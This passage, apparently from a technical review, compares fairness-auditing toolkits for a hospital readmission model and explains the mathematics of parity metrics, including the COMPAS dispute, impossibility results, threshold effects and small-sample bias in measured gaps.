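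A mark in a table also doesn't show how well a function works. Delaney and colleagues trained a decision tree on the Adult data set, a standard benchmark for predicting income, until it made no errors on the training data. With Fairlearn's reduction method, the gap in true positive rates was zero on the training data but 8.8 percentage points on the test data. With OxonFair, which sets its thresholds on separate validation data, the test gap was 1.1 points at the same accuracy of 81%. Delaney and colleagues picked a setting that suits OxonFair, their own tool, since Fairlearn's method has nothing to correct when a model has memorised its training data. Still, a hospital using default settings could easily make the same mistake.

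The results for mitigation on real patients are also discouraging. In *FairSelect*, Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026) tested mitigation methods on models that predict stroke within two years, using data from 11,160 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Only 22.3% of the runs with a single method narrowed the equalized odds gap, and on average the gap grew by 7 points. Combining methods did little better, narrowing the gap in 26.2% of runs. Toolkits that score higher in a comparison table because they offer many mitigation methods are therefore getting credit for something that may not help.

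### Calibration and combined groups

Ning, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *seeBias*, compare their R package with AIF360, Fairlearn and fairmodels, another R package, in prose rather than in a coverage table. They mainly object that the existing toolkits don't directly implement calibration checks. This is right about Fairlearn, where the user has to supply the function, and nearly right about AIF360, whose subset scan tests calibration but only reports the group that fits worst. They also say that AIF360 offers somewhat basic visualisations, whereas Jesus and colleagues mark plotting as absent. The disagreement may be about whether AIF360's demonstration website counts as part of the package.

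seeBias draws a calibration curve for each group and plots the predicted rate against the observed one, with 95% intervals. One of the paper's case studies shows why this is useful. Ning and colleagues built a score to predict whether patients whose hearts had stopped outside hospital would regain a pulse. The true and false positive rates for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients were all within about 4 percentage points of those for white patients, so an audit of these rates would have found little wrong. But 59% of Asian patients in the data regained a pulse, compared with 33% of Black patients, and the model gave the two groups similar predictions. It underestimated the chances of Asian patients by a wide margin and overestimated those of Black patients.

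Souligne and Subbian (2026) write in *FairLogue* that AIF360, Aequitas, Fairlearn and similar packages "do not natively support" assessments of several demographic attributes at once. That is fair to say of Aequitas, which handles one attribute at a time, but wrong about the other two. Fairlearn has supported multiple sensitive features since version 0.5.0, which introduced MetricFrame, and AIF360 can compute a metric for every combination of attributes. Three months later, Souligne and colleagues wrote more accurately in *FairSelect* that support for combined groups "varies widely across implementations".

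FairLogue's argument for examining combined groups doesn't depend on its claim about other tools. Its test case is a model that predicts which glaucoma patients will need surgery within six months. The gap in selection rates was 10 percentage points by race, 7 by gender and 20 across combinations of the two. The model correctly predicted surgery for 78% of the white women who later had it but only 45% of the white men, a difference that an audit by race alone would have missed.

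Some of that increase is arithmetic. The selection rate for all women is a weighted average of the rates for Black women and white women, so it lies between them. The gap across combined groups therefore can't be smaller than the gap for either attribute alone, as long as both analyses cover the same people. Smaller groups also produce more extreme rates by chance. FairLogue tests for this by shuffling the group labels many times to see how large the disparities would be if group membership made no difference. In the glaucoma data, the disparities in error rates were no larger than chance would produce. Souligne and Subbian warn against reading this as proof of fairness, because the test can miss bias when group membership is only weakly linked to the outcome.

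### The RISED tables

The RISED paper contains the comparison closest to the hospital's needs, because most of its columns concern a finished model. Bellibatlu and colleagues use five columns: encoding stability, subgroup parity, threshold shifts, need alignment, and a combination of latency and consistent explanations. These are the five parts of RISED itself, which stands for Reliability, Inclusivity, Sensitivity, Equity and Deployability. RISED gets a full mark in all five columns, and no other entry gets more than one full mark.

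The choice of competitors makes that result less impressive. A full mark requires a packaged quantitative test, but five of the ten other entries are reporting guidelines, grading instruments or rubrics, which contain no software. CheckList is software, but it tests language models, not models of patient records. The other four entries, AIF360, Fairlearn, Aequitas and FairLens, are all fairness toolkits. Bellibatlu and colleagues say that no existing tool covers the same ground as RISED, but their table omits general-purpose testing packages such as Deepchecks or Giskard, which would test that claim much better.

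A separate table compares RISED with Fairlearn alone on nine capabilities. Fairlearn gets no mark in the row that combines bootstrap confidence intervals with a pass/fail rule based on them. Fairlearn lacks such a rule, but it added bootstrap intervals to MetricFrame in version 0.10.0, and Bellibatlu and colleagues used version 0.13 for their comparison. If they had split the row in two, Fairlearn would have had a mark for the intervals.

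In the same table, Fairlearn has a mark for AUC by subgroup but none for calibration by subgroup. Bellibatlu and colleagues are right that Fairlearn has no ready-made calibration error metric, but users can compute one with MetricFrame by writing a short function.

According to the paper's text, AIF360, Fairlearn, Aequitas and FairLens also lack "formal threshold-bearing tests" (tests with a pass mark) and decision rules based on bootstrap intervals. The claim about bootstrap-based rules is correct, but Aequitas does have a pass mark, its τ rule.

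On decision thresholds, Bellibatlu and colleagues give Aequitas a partial mark and Fairlearn none. They want to know how many patients would gain or lose a flag if the threshold moved, and they call this share the threshold flip rate. It is easier to get from the older toolkits than the table suggests. Raising the threshold can only remove flags and lowering it can only add them, so the flip rate equals the difference between the two selection rates:

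flip rate = |selection rate at the new threshold − selection rate at the old one|

In the readmission example, cutting the programme from 270 places to 150 lowers the selection rate from 18% to 10%. The flip rate is therefore 8%, or 120 of the 1,500 patients. Aequitas and Fairlearn can both calculate the two selection rates for each subgroup, so the user can get each subgroup's flip rate by subtracting. RISED adds a standard range of thresholds, a limit on the flip rate and a verdict.

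The table's ratings for need alignment are too high for the older toolkits. AIF360, Fairlearn and Aequitas all get partial marks, although none has a function that compares scores with a separate measure of need. A user can rerun an audit with another label, but any software that accepts labels allows that.

Bellibatlu and colleagues also compare RISED with five reporting standards and guidelines. They list fifteen common requirements and say that RISED turns ten of them into calculations. The other five, including the justification of the sample size and the assessment of clinical impact, need human judgement. The comparison is useful because it shows which requirements software can't assess on its own. RISED's report can't replace an expert audit because it leaves out these five requirements, although Bellibatlu and colleagues say that RISED produces in under a minute "an equivalent structured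 numerical report" to an audit lasting several days.

### Broader testing tools

Several other tools overlap with the three toolkits, including Google's TensorFlow Fairness Indicators. *FairAIED* (2024), a review of fairness in educational AI, describes it as computing common fairness metrics for classifiers with two or more classes. It can show those metrics at several decision thresholds, so it suits the hospital's threshold question. Delaney and colleagues note that it measures bias but has no methods for reducing it, which hardly matters for an evaluation before release.

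Google's What-If Tool is a visual interface for exploring a model. *Harnessing value from data science in business* (2021) describes how users can try different thresholds and fairness criteria and see the effects. They can also pick one case and find the most similar case that got a different prediction. This compares two different people, so it doesn't test encoding stability, which requires comparing two records of the same person.

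Microsoft's Responsible AI Toolbox combines fairness assessment with error analysis and explanations of the model's predictions. AI Verify, a testing framework from Singapore, covers fairness, robustness and explanation. Deepchecks times the model's predictions and searches for weak segments, which are groups of cases where the model performs badly. The fairness toolkits leave out these checks or handle them only partly. Giskard tests how predictions change when the inputs change slightly. This is the basic method for testing encoding stability, but the hospital would have to make sure the changes match real differences in its records, such as a switch of laboratory units.

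EquiBoots, a smaller package, concentrates on sampling uncertainty. Its *Bootstrap Estimate Evaluation* describes bootstrap estimates of group metrics and tests of whether differences between groups are statistically significant. It recommends more than 5,000 resamples, while Fairlearn's guide suggests that about 100 can give reasonable estimates. EquiBoots also has a ready-made function that draws calibration curves for each group with confidence intervals, so the hospital could check subgroup calibration without using RISED.

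Whether these projects will last is another matter. Mim, Vares and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?*, studied public code repositories with data up to 2024. Their findings for the tools discussed here were mixed:

| Tool | Activity up to 2024 |
|---|---|
| Responsible AI Toolbox | Active, with 637 accepted code contributions in 2022, but more than 200 days on average to resolve an issue |
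| Aequitas | Active, with steady but moderate interest and similarly slow resolution of issues |
| Fairness Indicators | Developers accepted a high share of proposed changes |
| What-If Tool | Early surge of interest, then gradual decline |
| Giskard | Most stars (users' bookmarks) of any project in the study, with a recent rise in contributions |

Activity in 2024 is weak evidence that a tool is still being maintained in late 2026. Before relying on any of these tools, the hospital should check that the latest release still works with its version of Python and that someone has answered recent bug reports.

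### A corrected matrix

The matrix below is based on the documentation of the three original toolkits and the papers on seeBias, FairLogue and RISED. "Ready-made", "pluggable" and "absent" mean the same as in the earlier table of the three toolkits. The matrix omits the broader tools because the descriptions above would fill only one or two entries for each.

| Question | AIF360 | Fairlearn | Aequitas | seeBias | FairLogue | RISED |
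|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup parity | Ready-made | Ready-made | Ready-made | Ready-made | Ready-made | Ready-made in part |
| Calibration | Ready-made in part | Pluggable | Absent | Ready-made | Absent | Ready-made |
| Sampling uncertainty | Absent | Ready-made | Ready-made | Ready-made | Ready-made | Ready-made |
| Threshold sensitivity | Pluggable | Pluggable | Ready-made | Ready-made in part | Pluggable | Ready-made |
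| Encoding stability | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Ready-made, but the user supplies the re-encodings |
| Need alignment | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Ready-made, but the user supplies the need measure |
| Inference latency | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Ready-made |

Bellibatlu and colleagues give RISED the only complete row in their main table, including a full mark for subgroup parity. But in their table comparing it with Fairlearn, they concede that it doesn't cover demographic parity or equalized odds, the two measures that fairness toolkits are best known for. RISED tests parity by comparing AUC between subgroups. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so two groups could have the same AUC and very different chances of getting a place in the care programme.

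RISED is listed as ready-made for encoding stability because the package calculates how many decisions change when the inputs change. But it has no information about how a particular hospital's records vary. In the paper's main example, Bellibatlu and colleagues added random noise to the inputs and multiplied patients' ages by 1.05 or 1.06. They describe the noise as a baseline, not a final clinical test, and tell users to build tests from real changes, such as a switch to a new version of the diagnosis codes. A hospital would have to build those tests whichever tool it used.

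For need alignment, the user has to find a measure of need that is independent of both the label and the model's features, and RISED calculates how closely the model's scores follow it. Bellibatlu and colleagues exclude this result from the decision on whether the model passes because it depends so heavily on the chosen measure. That is sensible, but it means the full mark in their table is for a diagnostic that can't block a release.

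seeBias gets partial credit for threshold sensitivity because it plots only some results across thresholds. One is the number of patients the model has to flag, on average, to find one true positive. At a precision of 30%, for instance, that number is 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3. FairLogue lets the user set the threshold, so an analyst can repeat the audit at another one and compare the results. Its uncertainty entry rests on the shuffling test and an optional bootstrap. Aequitas gets its entry for significance tests, although these don't show how large a gap might be, as an interval would.

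Bellibatlu and colleagues are right that the three original toolkits lack packaged tests for encoding stability, need alignment and latency. Their case is much weaker for sampling uncertainty and threshold sensitivity. Other open-source testing tools do address latency and encoding stability, since Deepchecks times predictions and Giskard perturbs inputs.

### Is an empty cell a defect?

One view is that empty cells don't matter much, because evaluators can use more than one tool. *The Right Tool for the Job* argues that evaluators should know which tool is appropriate at each phase of building a model. On this view, it makes little sense to criticise Fairlearn for not measuring latency, which is outside its purpose. The developers of broader tools partly agree. Bellibatlu and colleagues call RISED and Fairlearn complementary. Ning and colleagues left mitigation out of seeBias to keep it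 simple, and suggest using it alongside AIF360, Fairlearn or fairmodels when a model needs mitigation.

Narrow tools are also easier to maintain. Among the active projects that Mim and colleagues studied, enhancement requests usually took longer to resolve than other issues. A slowly maintained toolkit, such as AIF360, might do better to keep its existing metrics correct than to add a timing module. The hospital's engineers can already time a prediction with standard software, and they will get a more useful answer by timing the whole system on the hospital's own computers.

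Bellamy and colleagues were already arguing for integration in 2018, when they presented AIF360 as a way to unify scattered efforts at measuring and reducing bias. Jesus and colleagues complain that users of AIF360 and Fairlearn need other packages for basic tasks such as splitting the data and tuning a model, and that each package's methods don't always behave consistently. Ning and colleagues acknowledge that AIF360 and Fairlearn let users add their own metrics, but say this flexibility can be hard for people new to fairness evaluation. For example, a beginner who doesn't know that calibration matters won't write a function to check it.

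Bellibatlu and colleagues also argue that data scientists usually report a model's statistical performance while engineers deal with its speed, and that nobody may be responsible for putting the two together. A single report with a line for each question would at least make a missing answer visible.

Using several tools also creates work that a coverage table doesn't show. The tools require different data formats and sometimes use the same name for different metrics, as Aequitas and AIF360 do with statistical parity. They may also compare different groups by default. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Fairlearn and RISED on the same model, Fairlearn's AUC gap was 0.031 and RISED's was 0.059. Both figures were correct, but the researchers had used Fairlearn to compare only racial groups, while RISED reported the largest gap across race, sex, age and insurance. Someone has to check for such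 differences before putting the figures in the same report.

The argument for integration depends on the claim that people run more checks when one tool includes more of them. This is plausible, but none of these papers tests it. A fairly simple test would be to give some teams a single integrated package and others a set of narrow tools, ask them all to evaluate the same flawed model, and count how many of the flaws each team finds.

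A toolkit's default output is more likely to influence whether analysts check some questions than others. Calibration and threshold sensitivity need only the scores, outcomes and group labels, which toolkit users normally already have. Including these checks in the standard output would therefore take little work, and it would probably change what people check, because an analyst who skips them probably didn't think of them. Their absence from Fairlearn's default output is a defect.

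Encoding stability and need alignment are different because the hard part is finding out how records vary between clinics, or which patients needed care and didn't get it. Once the hospital has that information, a package can do the calculation. If the package supplies a convenient substitute, such as random noise in place of real coding changes, the model may pass without being tested for the problem the hospital was worried about. Lee and Singh warned that a poorly designed toolkit could "engender false confidence in flawed algorithms", and a comparison table that marks such a check as covered can do that more easily than one that leaves the cell empty.

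## What the mathematics says a parity figure can and cannot show

A toolkit with every feature in the matrix above could still produce misleading numbers. A parity metric depends on the decision threshold, how common the outcome is in each subgroup, how risk varies within each subgroup, and how many people are in the test set. Better software can address some of the problems this causes, but others follow from the arithmetic of the metric itself.

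### The gap depends on the threshold

Suppose the hospital scores 100 patients from subgroup A and 100 from subgroup B, and the scores take only four values:

| Score | Patients in A | Patients in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 30 |
| 0.45 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 25 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 5 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the model flags 30 patients from each subgroup, so demographic parity holds exactly. At 0.4, it flags 50% of A and 70% of B. At 0.75, it flags 10% of A and 5% of B. With A as the reference group, the selection rates would pass Aequitas's τ rule at 0.5 but fail it at 0.4, because B gets too many flags, and at 0.75, because B gets too few.

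The gap at threshold t is P(S ≥ t | A) − P(S ≥ t | B). It is zero at every threshold only if the two subgroups have identical score distributions. Here A has more patients at both the bottom and the top of the range, so the gap changes sign as the threshold rises. The same reversal can occur with any two groups that have similar average scores but different spreads.

Gaps in error rates also change with the threshold, and not always in the same direction. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) evaluates a model across a range of thresholds. As the threshold rose, the gap in false positive rates shrank towards zero while the gap in false negative rates grew towards 1, the largest possible value. This is partly arithmetic, because when the threshold is so high that the model flags almost nobody, every group has almost no false positives and the gap in false positive rates has to be small.

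### Base rates and the COMPAS dispute

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS risk scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for both groups, because similar shares of the black and white defendants with that rating went on to reoffend.

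Both sides had their numbers broadly right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains how this can happen with an identity that holds for any group and any threshold:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. The base rate, p, is the share of the group that has the outcome. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, which equals 1 minus the false discovery rate.

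The identity comes from counting the cells of the confusion matrix. In a group of n people, np have the outcome, and the model flags np(1 − FNR) of them. For each of these true positives there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. Dividing the number of false positives by the n(1 − p) people without the outcome gives the formula.

Suppose a model has a PPV of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.35 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.3. In the first group, it finds 325 of the 500 positives and wrongly flags about 217 of the 500 negatives, a false positive rate of 0.43. In the second, it finds 195 of the 300 positives and wrongly flags 130 of the 700 negatives, a rate of 0.19. The false positive rates have to differ as long as the PPV and the false negative rate stay equal across the groups.

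In Chouldechova's data, 51% of the 3,696 black defendants and 39% of the 2,454 white defendants reoffended within two years. If the two groups had equal PPVs and equal false negative rates, the false positive rate for black defendants would have to be 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual false positive rate was nearly twice as high for black defendants, and the rest of the difference reflects their lower false negative rate. Some critics said ProPublica should have used a cut-off of 7 on the ten-point scale instead of 4, but Chouldechova found large imbalances at 7 as well.

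Chouldechova describes three options, which are to let the false negative rates, the false positive rates or the PPVs differ. The first can make one group's false negative rate very high. Matching the two false positive rates while holding the PPV for black defendants at the white level of 0.591 would raise black defendants' false negative rate to around 0.7. She thinks letting the PPVs differ may be the best choice in some cases, since even a small difference allows a wide range of error rates.

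The identity can also help the hospital interpret its results. In the original readmission example, A's false positive rate was 1.43 times B's. The difference in base rates, 12% versus 10%, accounts for a factor of 1.23. A's higher true positive rate contributes another factor of 1.25, and its slightly higher PPV reduces the product to 1.43. None of the toolkits prints this breakdown, though it can be computed from the confusion matrix alone.

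The same arithmetic applies when error rates are similar but base rates differ. In the cardiac arrest data, Ning and colleagues found a notably lower PPV for Black patients despite small gaps in true and false positive rates. A lower base rate can produce this pattern. If two groups had base rates of 50% and 30%, and a positive prediction doubled the odds of regaining a pulse in both, the PPVs would be about 67% and 46%.

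### The same conflict without a threshold

The conflict remains without a threshold. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) consider three conditions on the scores. The scores must be calibrated within each group, and the two groups must have the same average score both among people with the outcome and among people without it. They prove that a model can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

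A short version of the argument uses only averages. Let y be the average score of people with the outcome and x the average score of people without it, and suppose both are the same in the two groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate p, so

p = p·y + (1 − p)·x, which gives p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y).

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. The exception is x = 0 and y = 1, where the fraction is undefined and the model predicts perfectly.

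Few hospitals will have either a perfect model or exactly equal base rates. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a model can come close to meeting all three conditions only when it is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The base rates in the readmission example, 12% and 10%, are close, so the conflict there is fairly mild. The theorem applies to any method of assigning scores, including a doctor's judgement, so replacing the model with a person would not avoid the conflict.

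### Different error rates under one threshold

Now suppose the scores in the small example are the patients' true risks, so that exactly 20% of those who score 0.2 return, and so on. Then 39 patients in A and 43 in B return, and the rates at each threshold are:

| Threshold | True positive rate, A | True positive rate, B | False positive rate, A | False positive rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 74% | 86% | 34% | 58% |
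| 0.5 | 51% | 44% | 16% | 19% |
| 0.75 | 21% | 9% | 3% | 2% |

The model treats patients with the same risk the same way and makes no systematic error about anyone's risk, but it still violates equalized odds at all three thresholds. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) call this problem infra-marginality in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. They argue that fairness concerns decisions at the margin, which could go either way, while error rates also depend on everyone far from the margin.

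They argue for a single threshold by comparing costs and benefits. If a place in the programme costs c and brings a benefit b to a patient who would otherwise return, the hospital should offer a place when the patient's risk times b is at least c. The risk threshold is therefore c/b for every group.

They apply the same reasoning to pretrial detention, using a model they fitted to the Broward County data. About 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for violent offences. If society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime, the threshold for detention is a 25% risk. The best way to equalise false positive rates under that trade-off would be to set thresholds of 31% for black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The 2018 text prints these two figures the other way round, apparently by mistake, since that would widen the gap in false positive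 rates and the paper later describes the white threshold as too strict.) Courts would then detain a white defendant with a 20% risk and release a black defendant with a 30% risk.

False positive rates can also become equal because a model has become less accurate for one group. Corbett-Davies and Goel's model ranked black defendants by risk slightly more accurately than white defendants, with AUCs of 0.76 and 0.75, although black defendants had a much higher false positive rate. They then made the scores for black defendants less accurate by grouping low-risk and high-risk people together and giving them all the average score. The false positive rates became equal only when the AUC for black defendants had fallen to 0.57, barely better than chance.

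Changes in who gets counted have a similar effect. If the hospital started admitting 40 more patients from A with trivial complaints, and none of them got a flag or returned, A's false positive rate at the 0.5 threshold would fall from 10/61 to 10/101, even though nothing would have changed for the original patients.

Calibration doesn't guarantee fairness either. If the hospital gave all 100 patients in B a score of 0.43, the scores would still be calibrated, because 43 of the patients return. But at a threshold of 0.5, nobody in B would get a place. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this kind of averaging to redlining, in which banks refused loans to whole neighbourhoods and ignored the finances of individual applicants.

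Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, conclude that common fairness constraints typically lead to "strongly Pareto dominated" policies, meaning that an available alternative does better on all the aims in question. In simulations reported in *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019), a constraint on selection rates also made results worse, increasing both classification error and infra-marginality by about 8–10%, whereas more accurate models had less infra-marginality. In one data set, a constraint on false discovery rates raised those rates for both groups.

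### Why report error rates at all?

Chouldechova answers that people bear the consequences of errors whatever causes them. She considers a simple policy in which a high-risk rating brings the maximum penalty and a low-risk rating the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between two groups then equals the difference in false positive rates multiplied by the range of penalties. Other characteristics might explain some of that difference, but a substantial gap remained after adjusting for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge, which reduced the odds ratio for a false high-risk rating from about 2.6 to 1.7.

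In the law review article *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman argues that equal predictive value concerns what a decision-maker should believe about a person with a given score, whereas fairness usually concerns what the decision-maker should do. In her view, a difference between groups in the ratio of false positive to false negative rates isn't itself unfair, but it is a reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the model is compounding an earlier injustice.

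Her ratio would give the hospital a warning at some thresholds and not at others. In the small example, it is 0.34 for A and 0.35 for B at a threshold of 0.5, but 1.3 and 4.1 at 0.4. An investigation at 0.4 would find only that the groups have different risk distributions. The ratio can therefore give false alarms, but it can still be useful if someone checks what caused them.

Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, objects to the standard that Corbett-Davies and Goel start from. He argues that most definitions of fairness count a decision as biased when it departs from maximising the decision-maker's profits or similar interests. He would rather study how automated decisions change people's welfare between and within groups. A hospital that set its threshold to maximise its savings could treat patients at equal risk alike and still leave out those who would gain most from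 care.

Corbett-Davies and Goel make a strong case against forcing error rates to be equal. Their case against reporting them is weaker because it assumes that the scores reflect true risk. An audit is supposed to check this, and biased labels could make an inaccurate score look accurate. The hospital should report error rates alongside base rates and score distributions, and treat a gap as a reason to investigate.

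### Gaps that come from small samples

Even if the hospital chose the right rates to compare, the measured gap between the highest and lowest would tend to be larger than the true gap. Suppose the true selection rate is 30% in every group, so the true gap is zero, and the test set has 50 people per group. Each observed rate has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 50), or 6.5 percentage points. The expected gap between two groups is 1.13 times the standard error, or about 7 points. Among eight groups, the expected gap between the highest and lowest is 2.85 times the standard error, or about 18 points.

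Noise pushes the highest observed rate up and the lowest one down, so the error always makes the gap look larger. With eight groups, the highest and lowest rates would typically be about 39% and 21%, a ratio of 0.53. An audit using the four-fifths rule would usually report a problem where there was none.

It also makes comparisons between attributes unreliable. If the hospital tested 400 patients, the expected gap would be under 4 points between two equal-sized sex groups and 18 points across eight equal-sized racial groups, even with perfect parity on both attributes. The model would appear much less fair by race than by sex. Reducing the expected gap across eight groups to 5 points would take about 680 patients per group.

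*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) examined six ways of summarising differences across groups, including the difference and ratio used in Fairlearn and the generalized entropy index used in AIF360. In simulations with 5,000 people divided into 5 to 150 groups, all six overstated the true differences.

Their proposed correction applies to the variance of the rates across groups, not to the gap between the highest and lowest. The expected variance of the observed rates is the true variance plus the average sampling variance, so they subtract an estimate of the latter:

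corrected variance = observed variance − (1/K) Σ Yₖ(1 − Yₖ)/nₖ,

where K is the number of groups, Yₖ is the observed rate in group k and nₖ is the number of people used to calculate it. They replace a negative result with zero.

Suppose the model flags 10, 12, 13, 15, 15, 17, 18 and 20 people in eight groups of 50. The gap between the highest and lowest rates is 20 percentage points. The observed variance is 0.00434, equivalent to a standard deviation of 6.6 points. Subtracting the average sampling variance of 0.00412 leaves 0.00022, or a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so chance alone would produce nearly all the observed variation.

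Fairlearn offers bootstrap intervals, but bootstrapping increases the upward bias because resampling adds more noise. In the example with eight equal groups, the observed gap would average 18 points, and the gap in the resampled data would average about 26. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract roughly twice the sampling variance when they bootstrap. In their test on 100 simulated groups with no true differences, the resulting 95% intervals contained the true variance more than 99% of the time, while intervals with a single correction or none never contained it.

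The correction can change the conclusion of an audit. Lum and colleagues trained a model on the Adult income data and measured how much its true positive rate varied by race and by age. The uncorrected intervals excluded zero for both attributes, while the corrected ones included it. Some groups were tiny, such as the oldest age band, which made up 0.1% of the test set.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes another remedy, "significant excess", which compares each subgroup with everyone else. It counts only the distance from zero to the nearer end of the gap's confidence interval, or nothing if the interval includes zero. A gap of 10 points with an interval from 2 to 18 counts as 2 points, while the same gap with an interval from −5 to 25 counts as zero. This prevents noise from adding up across many subgroups. But a score of zero could mean either that there is no gap or that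 the subgroup is too small for one to be detected, so the hospital would need to see the intervals as well.

In very small groups, the bootstrap can fail completely. If the model flags none of five patients, every resample of those patients also has a selection rate of zero, so the bootstrap interval runs from zero to zero. An exact 95% interval would run from zero to about 52%. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that bootstrap intervals are unreliable for extremely small samples and uses Bayesian modelling for sparse subgroups instead.

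### Measures that need no threshold

Several fairness measures use the whole score distribution, so they do not require a threshold. The simplest are the average scores of people with and without the outcome, which AIF360 reports as its generalized true and false positive rates.

ABROCA measures the area between two groups' ROC curves. An ROC curve shows the true positive rate at each false positive rate as the threshold varies. If ROC_A(v) is A's true positive rate when its false positive rate is v, then

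ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |ROC_A(v) − ROC_B(v)| dv.

Two groups can have the same AUC and still have a positive ABROCA, because their curves may cross.

Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, define cross-group AUC, or xAUC, as the probability that a random positive from one group scores above a random negative from the other:

xAUC(A, B) = P(score of a positive in A > score of a negative in B).

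Here are the results for the small example, counting ties as half:

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC within the group | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Cross-group AUC, using this group's positives | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Average score of patients who returned | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average score of patients who did not return | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| ABROCA (one figure for both groups) | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Judging by the AUCs, the model seems to work better for A, but judging by the cross-group AUCs, A's returning patients seem to be at a disadvantage when they compete with B's patients for places. Kallus and Zhou found a larger version of this pattern in COMPAS data, where they trained a model to rank people who did not reoffend above people who committed a violent offence. The AUC was 0.737 for black defendants and 0.701 for white defendants. But the model ranked a black non-reoffender above a white reoffender only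 60% of the time, while it ranked a white non-reoffender above a black reoffender 81% of the time.

Within-group AUC misses this because it never compares people from different groups, even though they compete for the same places. RISED's parity test compares each subgroup's AUC, so it would miss the problem too. However, a gap in cross-group AUC doesn't prove that the model is at fault. The small example has a 9-point gap even though its scores are the true risks. Kallus and Zhou themselves caution that treating such a gap as wrong when base rates differ involves a value judgement.

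Random differences between the curves always add to ABROCA, because it can't be negative. *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (Borchers and Baker, 2024) found that ABROCA is skewed towards larger values when the groups have similar AUCs and the samples are small. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (Borchers, 2025) found that no standard distribution fits ABROCA well. It recommends a randomization test that shuffles the group labels, as FairLogue's does.

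That test needs a lot of data. In simulations with 1,000 test cases split evenly between two groups, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in AUC only when the true difference was at least 0.1. It could not reliably detect a difference of 0.05 even with 2,000 cases. It also had low power at 2,000 cases when 90% of people belonged to one group or had the same outcome. The readmission test set has 1,500 patients, and 89% of them did not return, so Borchers's results suggest that the hospital could easily miss a substantial difference.

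The main difficulty with threshold-free measures is that the hospital has to use a threshold, and more data wouldn't solve this. The care programme takes 18% of patients, so the order of patients near the bottom of the list has no effect on who gets a place, but it affects every measure in the table. Averages can also hide reversals. In the small example, the gap in selection rates averages 4 points in B's favour across all thresholds from 0 to 1, but it is 20 points at 0.4 and favours A at 0.75.

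Similar ROC curves don't guarantee similar error rates, because a single threshold can put two groups at different points on the same curve. Ning and colleagues found this in a model trained on COMPAS data to predict reoffending. The ROC curves showed no obvious disparity, but the true and false positive rates were higher for black defendants than for white men. ABROCA can miss this difference because it compares the groups at equal false positive rates, not at a shared threshold.

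### What better software could change

The threshold problem is the easiest to fix. A toolkit could plot each group's selection and error rates across the thresholds the hospital might use, and mark the current one. It could also print the base rates and show how much of any gap in false positive rates they account for. Both additions need only data the toolkits already accept.

Software could remove most of the upward bias in summaries across groups by using a corrected variance, or it could at least show the gap that chance alone would produce. Estimates for small subgroups would still be uncertain. If a subgroup has five patients in the test set, the hospital needs to test the model on more patients from that subgroup or accept that it knows little about how the model treats them.

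No toolkit can make an imperfect model satisfy calibration and both balance conditions when base rates differ. Scores and recorded outcomes alone also cannot show whether a difference in base rates reflects real need or the way the hospital recorded the outcome. The hospital has to decide which errors matter most for a care programme, and it should do so before the audit, because afterwards it could pick a condition that its model already meets.

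## Experiments that vary the data, the training run or the threshold

A default audit with AIF360, Fairlearn or Aequitas describes one set of predictions from one trained model, one test set and usually one threshold. If the hospital had split its records differently, trained the model again or picked another threshold, the gap between subgroups would have been different. Researchers have varied one of these factors many times and measured how much the gap changes. The changes they found range from a few thousandths to nearly the whole scale from 0 to 1.

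### Splitting the data again

Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018), in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, compared mitigation methods with ordinary models on five data sets. They split each data set at random ten times, using two thirds for training and one third for testing. Because the fairness measures varied so much between splits, they advised researchers to stop reporting results from a single split. Chance was bound to affect the results on the smallest data set, which covers 118 candidates for promotion in a fire department and leaves about 39 of them for testing. The results also varied on the Adult income data, which had about 30,000 usable rows.

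Re-splitting the data changes both the training set and the test set, so it can't show whether a fairness metric varies because the model is unstable or because the measurement is noisy. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025) separated the two on eight data sets in *From Fragile to Certified*. In one version, they drew 1,000 records, trained a model on them, measured its fairness and repeated this 10,000 times. In the other, they trained one model and redrew only the 1,000 records used to measure it. The fairness metrics varied widely, especially on HELOC, a data set of applications for home equity loans.

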